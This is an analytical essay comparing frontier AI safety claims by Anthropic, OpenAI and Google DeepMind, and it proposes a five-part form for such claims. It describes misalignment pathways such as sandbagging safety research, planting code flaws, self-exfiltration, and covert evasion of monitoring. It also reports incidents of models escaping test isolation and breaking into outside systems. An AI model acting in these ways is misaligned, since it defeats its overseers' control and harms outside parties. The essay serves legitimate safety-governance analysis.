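The rating mainly concerns two models, Claude Mythos 5 and one Anthropic calls Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, for instance to write software and generate training data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has no plans to release it. The public therefore can't test one of the two main models the rating covers.

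Anthropic lists eight pathways to harm. A model could hold back effort on safety research or actively undermine it. It could plant flaws in code, or corrupt training data, to help later models. It could copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it unnoticed. It could also interfere with other AI developers or with major governments.

Anthropic then separates misalignment that staff have already seen from misalignment they haven't. It divides the unseen kind into pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour in most situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some. For each kind, Anthropic considers how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would do and how likely that harm is to get past its safeguards.

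| Misalignment | Likelihood that it exists | Harm it would do | Likelihood that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have observed it | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | Not rated separately | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (claim 4) | Low, combined with likelihood (claim 4) | Low (claim 5) |

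Three other claims support the table. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on. Claim 7 is that the list of eight pathways is sufficient. Claim 8 is that there is little risk that somebody will deliberately build misalignment into a model.

Much of the argument depends on claim 1, because Anthropic treats the absence of bad behaviour in its records as evidence that the models are safe. Suppose staff think there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly misaligned, then search and find nothing. Their estimate should fall to 1.1% if they would have caught such a model nine times in ten, but only to 8.2% if the model can hide well enough that they would have caught it two times in ten.

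Claim 3 shows how the pieces fit together. Anthropic concludes that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and gives four supporting arguments:

- Experience with earlier models makes it "unlikely".
- Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models make it "somewhat unlikely".
- The training of the current models makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- Tests of the current models' behaviour make it "unlikely".

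Several moderately strong arguments can together justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent. But the first and last arguments here both assume that staff would have noticed a misaligned model, so both become weaker if claim 1 is wrong. Anthropic also became less confident in the second argument after July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

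Anthropic acknowledges these weaknesses. It lists as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. That review may catch errors in the reasoning, but it can't support claim 1, because a model that was good at hiding misalignment could also write a reassuring review.

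This safety case lists its conditions better than most safety cases for frontier AI do. A critic can find the claim they doubt and see what else would fail if that claim were false. The threshold is much weaker than the list of conditions.

### What "very low" and "low" mean

None of the eight claims, as worded, contains a number. In its February report, Anthropic used examples to explain its terms for likelihood. It would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything the models did, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. These examples describe the two ends of a scale, and a company moves towards the second as its models do more of its work.

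Anthropic was more exact about severity. It prioritised sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a very large proportion, such as 50% or more. If the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, a 50% increase would make it 1.5 in 1,000. Anthropic did not give the starting chance there, so a reader can't convert the 50% into a level of risk. Anthropic also used "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats, and used the SB 53 definition, which refers to 50 deaths or injuries, only in separate compliance documents. Two Anthropic documents can therefore use the same phrase for harms of very different size.

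The public record contains three successive ratings:

| Report | Rating |
|---|---|
| February 2026, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026, on Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026, mainly on Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "Low" |

The risk rose between February and April but stayed in the same category, so a reader who followed only the category would have missed the increase. In April, Anthropic warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. If it had published even a rough range, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year, readers could have seen how close the risk was to the top of the range.

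Anthropic attributed the August increase to recent cybersecurity incidents, in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. It thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the new rating is partly a choice to be cautious. The definition of the harm also widened, from actions that raise the risk of future "catastrophic" outcomes in February to actions that raise the risk of "significantly harmful" ones in August. The wider definition could justify a higher rating even if the models had behaved as before. An auditor comparing the two ratings would need Anthropic to apply the August definition to the February models.

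The count of incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic reported three in July, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. Staff found it after discovering that their first search had missed a set of records. They then searched about 481 million records, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them and found no other case as serious. The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic already had evidence against its February rating without knowing it. Anthropic also still planned to assess a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported while testing Mythos 5.

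These corrections count partly in Anthropic's favour. A rating that changes after bad news is more informative than one that never does. thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but came to appreciate them because they contain alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose. But a reader can't tell from either the old rating or the new one how many more incidents would make the risk "moderate".

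US intelligence agencies dealt with a similar problem by giving such words fixed ranges. Their analysts use "very unlikely" for a chance of 5–20% and "likely" for 55–80%. On that scale, a "very unlikely" form of misalignment that safeguards are "likely" to stop would still get past them with a probability of:

- At the low end: 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%
- At the high end: 0.20 × 0.45 = 9%

Few people would call a 9% chance of catastrophe low, and Anthropic presumably means something far smaller by "very unlikely". But a reader who interprets those words using the probability scale intelligence analysts use could think the claim allows a 9% risk.

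### METR's reviews

In October 2026 METR published an outside review of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the deeper access METR's staff later received, so they could judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence Anthropic described, but not whether the description was accurate.

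Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made some minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions. Knowing this gives readers more reason to trust the review. But veto rights make a collection of such reviews harder to interpret, because readers never see the ones companies block. Suppose that 30 of 100 reviews are unfavourable and companies veto half of those. Readers then see 85 reviews, of which 15 are unfavourable. That is 18% instead of 30%, so developers look safer than the reviewers found them.

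Much of METR's disagreement with Anthropic over its risk reports has been about the support for the ratings rather than the ratings themselves. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's February conclusion about automated AI research but found the report's evidence for it inadequate, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A week after the October review, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the risk report's methodology. In November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but doubted that the models were still below their early warning threshold.

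That last dispute arose even though the threshold has both a number and a baseline. Anthropic starts to worry at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", as quoted by SiliconANGLE. It judged that this had not happened but was less confident in the assessment. If researchers knew only that effective compute grew between 60-fold and 100-fold last year, and took the policy's ninefold growth as the normal pace, progress would be between 1.9 and 2.1 times normal on a logarithmic scale, and both sides could defend their reading. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

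Anthropic had committed to a specific threshold, "a doubling", so METR could agree about the danger but question whether the models were still below that threshold. A vague threshold would have hidden this disagreement. Readers also know which measurement to ask for next.

Neither the October review nor the November review gives the public both good evidence and a full explanation of it. The October reviewers published everything they wanted to, but had seen only the company's own account. The November reviewers had seen far more, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative.

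### OpenAI's guidelines and Google DeepMind's framework

In September 2026 OpenAI called for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines are a template for future safety cases rather than a claim about a particular model, but they show which parts OpenAI thinks a claim needs.

The sign-off is the strongest part. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must look for weaknesses in the safety case, assess the risk independently and write a dissent report, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in performance reviews.

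The dissent report addresses one of the main failures in the Nimrod case, where nobody had the job of arguing that the aircraft was unsafe. The vetoes also help if the leaders judge independently. In that case, if each of three leaders would stop a dangerous run half the time, at least one would stop it 87.5% of the time. But the guidelines, like the US military's risk matrix, specify who decides and not how much risk is too much, so each leader has to judge when to use the veto.

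The guidelines also contain an event trigger. If staff find a new problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, they must activate a plan for pausing every affected run. This is a better expiry rule than Anthropic's, which lets a false rating stand until the next report. But the rule sets no end date, so a safety case could last indefinitely if nobody found a problem. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

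OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk covers a model's whole life in three stages, as described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026): research in an isolated environment, use by staff outside it, and release to the public. OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short. It reviews the model between stages, so a claim that was sufficient for one stage expires when the model moves to the next. This is appropriate because the conditions change. Staff use, for example, gives a model access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code.

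The *Preparedness Framework* sets the underlying standard for release. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a high level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The phrase has the same defect as "acceptable" in US federal computing.

OpenAI does publish one precise limit. Its control system must stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which an auditor could time. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. In September 2026 a model in training used a gap in its isolation to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A limit on the time between detection and shutdown would better indicate how much harm a model could do, and OpenAI already has the records to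 set one.

Google DeepMind's claims depend on capability thresholds. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, defines several of them by whether a model could cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Expected" implies a probability and "additional" implies a baseline, so the phrase resembles a marginal risk threshold. But it doesn't specify how much harm is severe, over what period, or against what baseline. When a model reaches a threshold, the company writes a safety case, which one of its governance bodies must find adequate before general release. The safety case has no fixed end date, but the company updates it as it learns more about threats.

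| Part | Anthropic's risk reports, on misalignment | OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | OpenAI's November account | Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Partly stated: "low", with no rate in the claims | Absent: left to the reviewers | Partly stated: 35 seconds to stop a job, no rate of harm | Partly stated: "severe" harm, no rate |
| Baseline | Partly stated: other developers' models, with no figure | Absent | Absent | Partly stated: "additional" harm; competitors' models in some cases |
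| Conditions | Stated: models, pathways, assumptions and limitations | Partly stated: topics each case must cover | Partly stated: main safeguards at each stage | Partly stated: left to each safety case |
| Validity window | Partly stated: coverage date and next report, no expiry | Partly stated: pause after a new problem, no end date | Partly stated: new review at each stage | Partly stated: updates, no end date |
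| Signatory | Stated, by position | Stated, by position | Partly stated: review and oversight bodies | Partly stated: a governance body |

The documents in the table have different purposes. Anthropic's report covers particular models on a particular date, while the others mainly describe how the companies will judge models. A safety case written under Google DeepMind's framework could contain much more than the framework itself, but the public would need to see it to know. The documents also differ in scope. Anthropic assesses its activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use. OpenAI applies its governance framework to models it has released and covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight.

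### Scores from systematic studies

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria fall into four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk. The most common gaps included missing quantitative risk limits and missing capability thresholds at which a company would pause development.

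The study also calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best practices found among the twelve. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other, but the remaining 48% would require practices that none of them had adopted. The study graded written frameworks rather than behaviour, so a score does not show whether a company follows its framework or whether its models are dangerous.

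METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes what AI companies' published safety policies have in common. Every policy in its original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds. Companies have largely agreed on what to measure in their models, but they have done much less to say how much harm they would accept.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and information sharing as well as risk assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI systems that match or exceed people. An overall grade is of little use to a signatory, because a company can earn it by protecting whistleblowers well without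 stating a risk threshold. The index also depends on what companies disclose, so it can't easily distinguish a company with poor safeguards from one that keeps good safeguards secret.

### One claim in five-part form

Anthropic's August claim about misalignment can be rewritten in the same form as the server-agent claim. The letters stand for figures missing from the published claims.

> As of 15 July 2026, the chance that Claude Mythos 5 or Model 2 tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions and so contributes to a catastrophe is at most A per B. This is C more than the risk from other developers' models. The claim assumes that neither model has strong covert capabilities, that the eight pathways cover the main ways such harm could happen, and that Anthropic's safeguards work as described. It holds until D. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judged the assessment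 adequate and decided to proceed.

Anthropic can't fill in A by running more tests. The rule of three needs independent trials, and a model that hides its aims would pass all of them. An honest figure would have to come from expert judgement, probably as a wide range. B is easier, because Anthropic only has to choose between a year, the time until its next report and as long as anyone uses the models. The choice can change the figure a lot, since a constant chance of 1 in 1,000 per month is about 1.2% over a year and 5.8% over five years.

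Estimating C requires information about competitors. In February, Anthropic committed to assessing both the risk its systems add to that from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. With the second figure, Anthropic can't excuse its own risk by saying that other developers do the same, and it can estimate that figure without competitors' confidential information. It still can't know C precisely, because other companies have unreleased models.

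Anthropic alone controls D. Given the coverage date of 15 July and a reporting cycle of up to six months, it could have written that the rating lapses on a specific day in early 2027 unless a new report renews it. It would also have to decide what happens on that day, such as a freeze on new internal uses of Model 2.

### Reasons for leaving parts out

Developers have three main reasons for publishing incomplete claims, and each justifies less than it first appears to.

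Security can justify secrecy about safeguards, since knowing exactly which requests a filter misses would help an attacker. In April, Anthropic removed some text from its public report because it expected that text to make misuse easier, and other text because it was commercially sensitive. But an attacker gains nothing from knowing a claim's end date or who signed it. A company could also publish a rate while keeping the details of the test secret, as long as an outside reviewer had seen them.

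The best reason for leaving a rate out of a threshold is that measurement is still immature, but that does not justify leaving out the rest. A developer that can't estimate a probability can still say which harms it counts and over what period. It can also give a range or name the result that would make it change its rating. METR and Anthropic had a useful argument about "a doubling" even though neither could measure it well.

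Developers also say that the field changes too quickly for fixed rules. OpenAI expected its safety-case guidelines to keep changing over the weeks after publication, as 卜 reports. Because rapid change makes evidence go out of date sooner, it justifies giving every claim an early expiry date as much as it justifies not copying a five-year certificate from another industry.

Omissions from a published safety claim would be easier to judge if developers chose a reason for each one from a shared public list and said whether any outsider had seen the missing material.

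| Label | Example in the rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Dangerous to publish | Details of how the safeguards work |
| Commercially sensitive | How much Model 2 speeds up Anthropic's research |
| Not yet measurable | A, the rate |
| Depends on others | C, the comparison with competitors |
| Not yet decided | B, the period, and D, the end date |

Regulators could then respond to each blank according to the reason given for it. They could fund research on what nobody can measure, collect confidential figures from several developers to estimate C, and set deadlines for decisions a company has not made. They could also notice if a company gave "not yet measurable" as its reason three years in a row while its competitors published a range.

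The labels would work only if someone checked them. A company that chose its own labels would be tempted to call an embarrassing figure commercially sensitive, and outsiders could not tell. METR's November assessment is a partial model because it lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. A reviewer with the same access could confirm that each label was accurate without revealing the withheld information, as long as the developer could not veto the finding.
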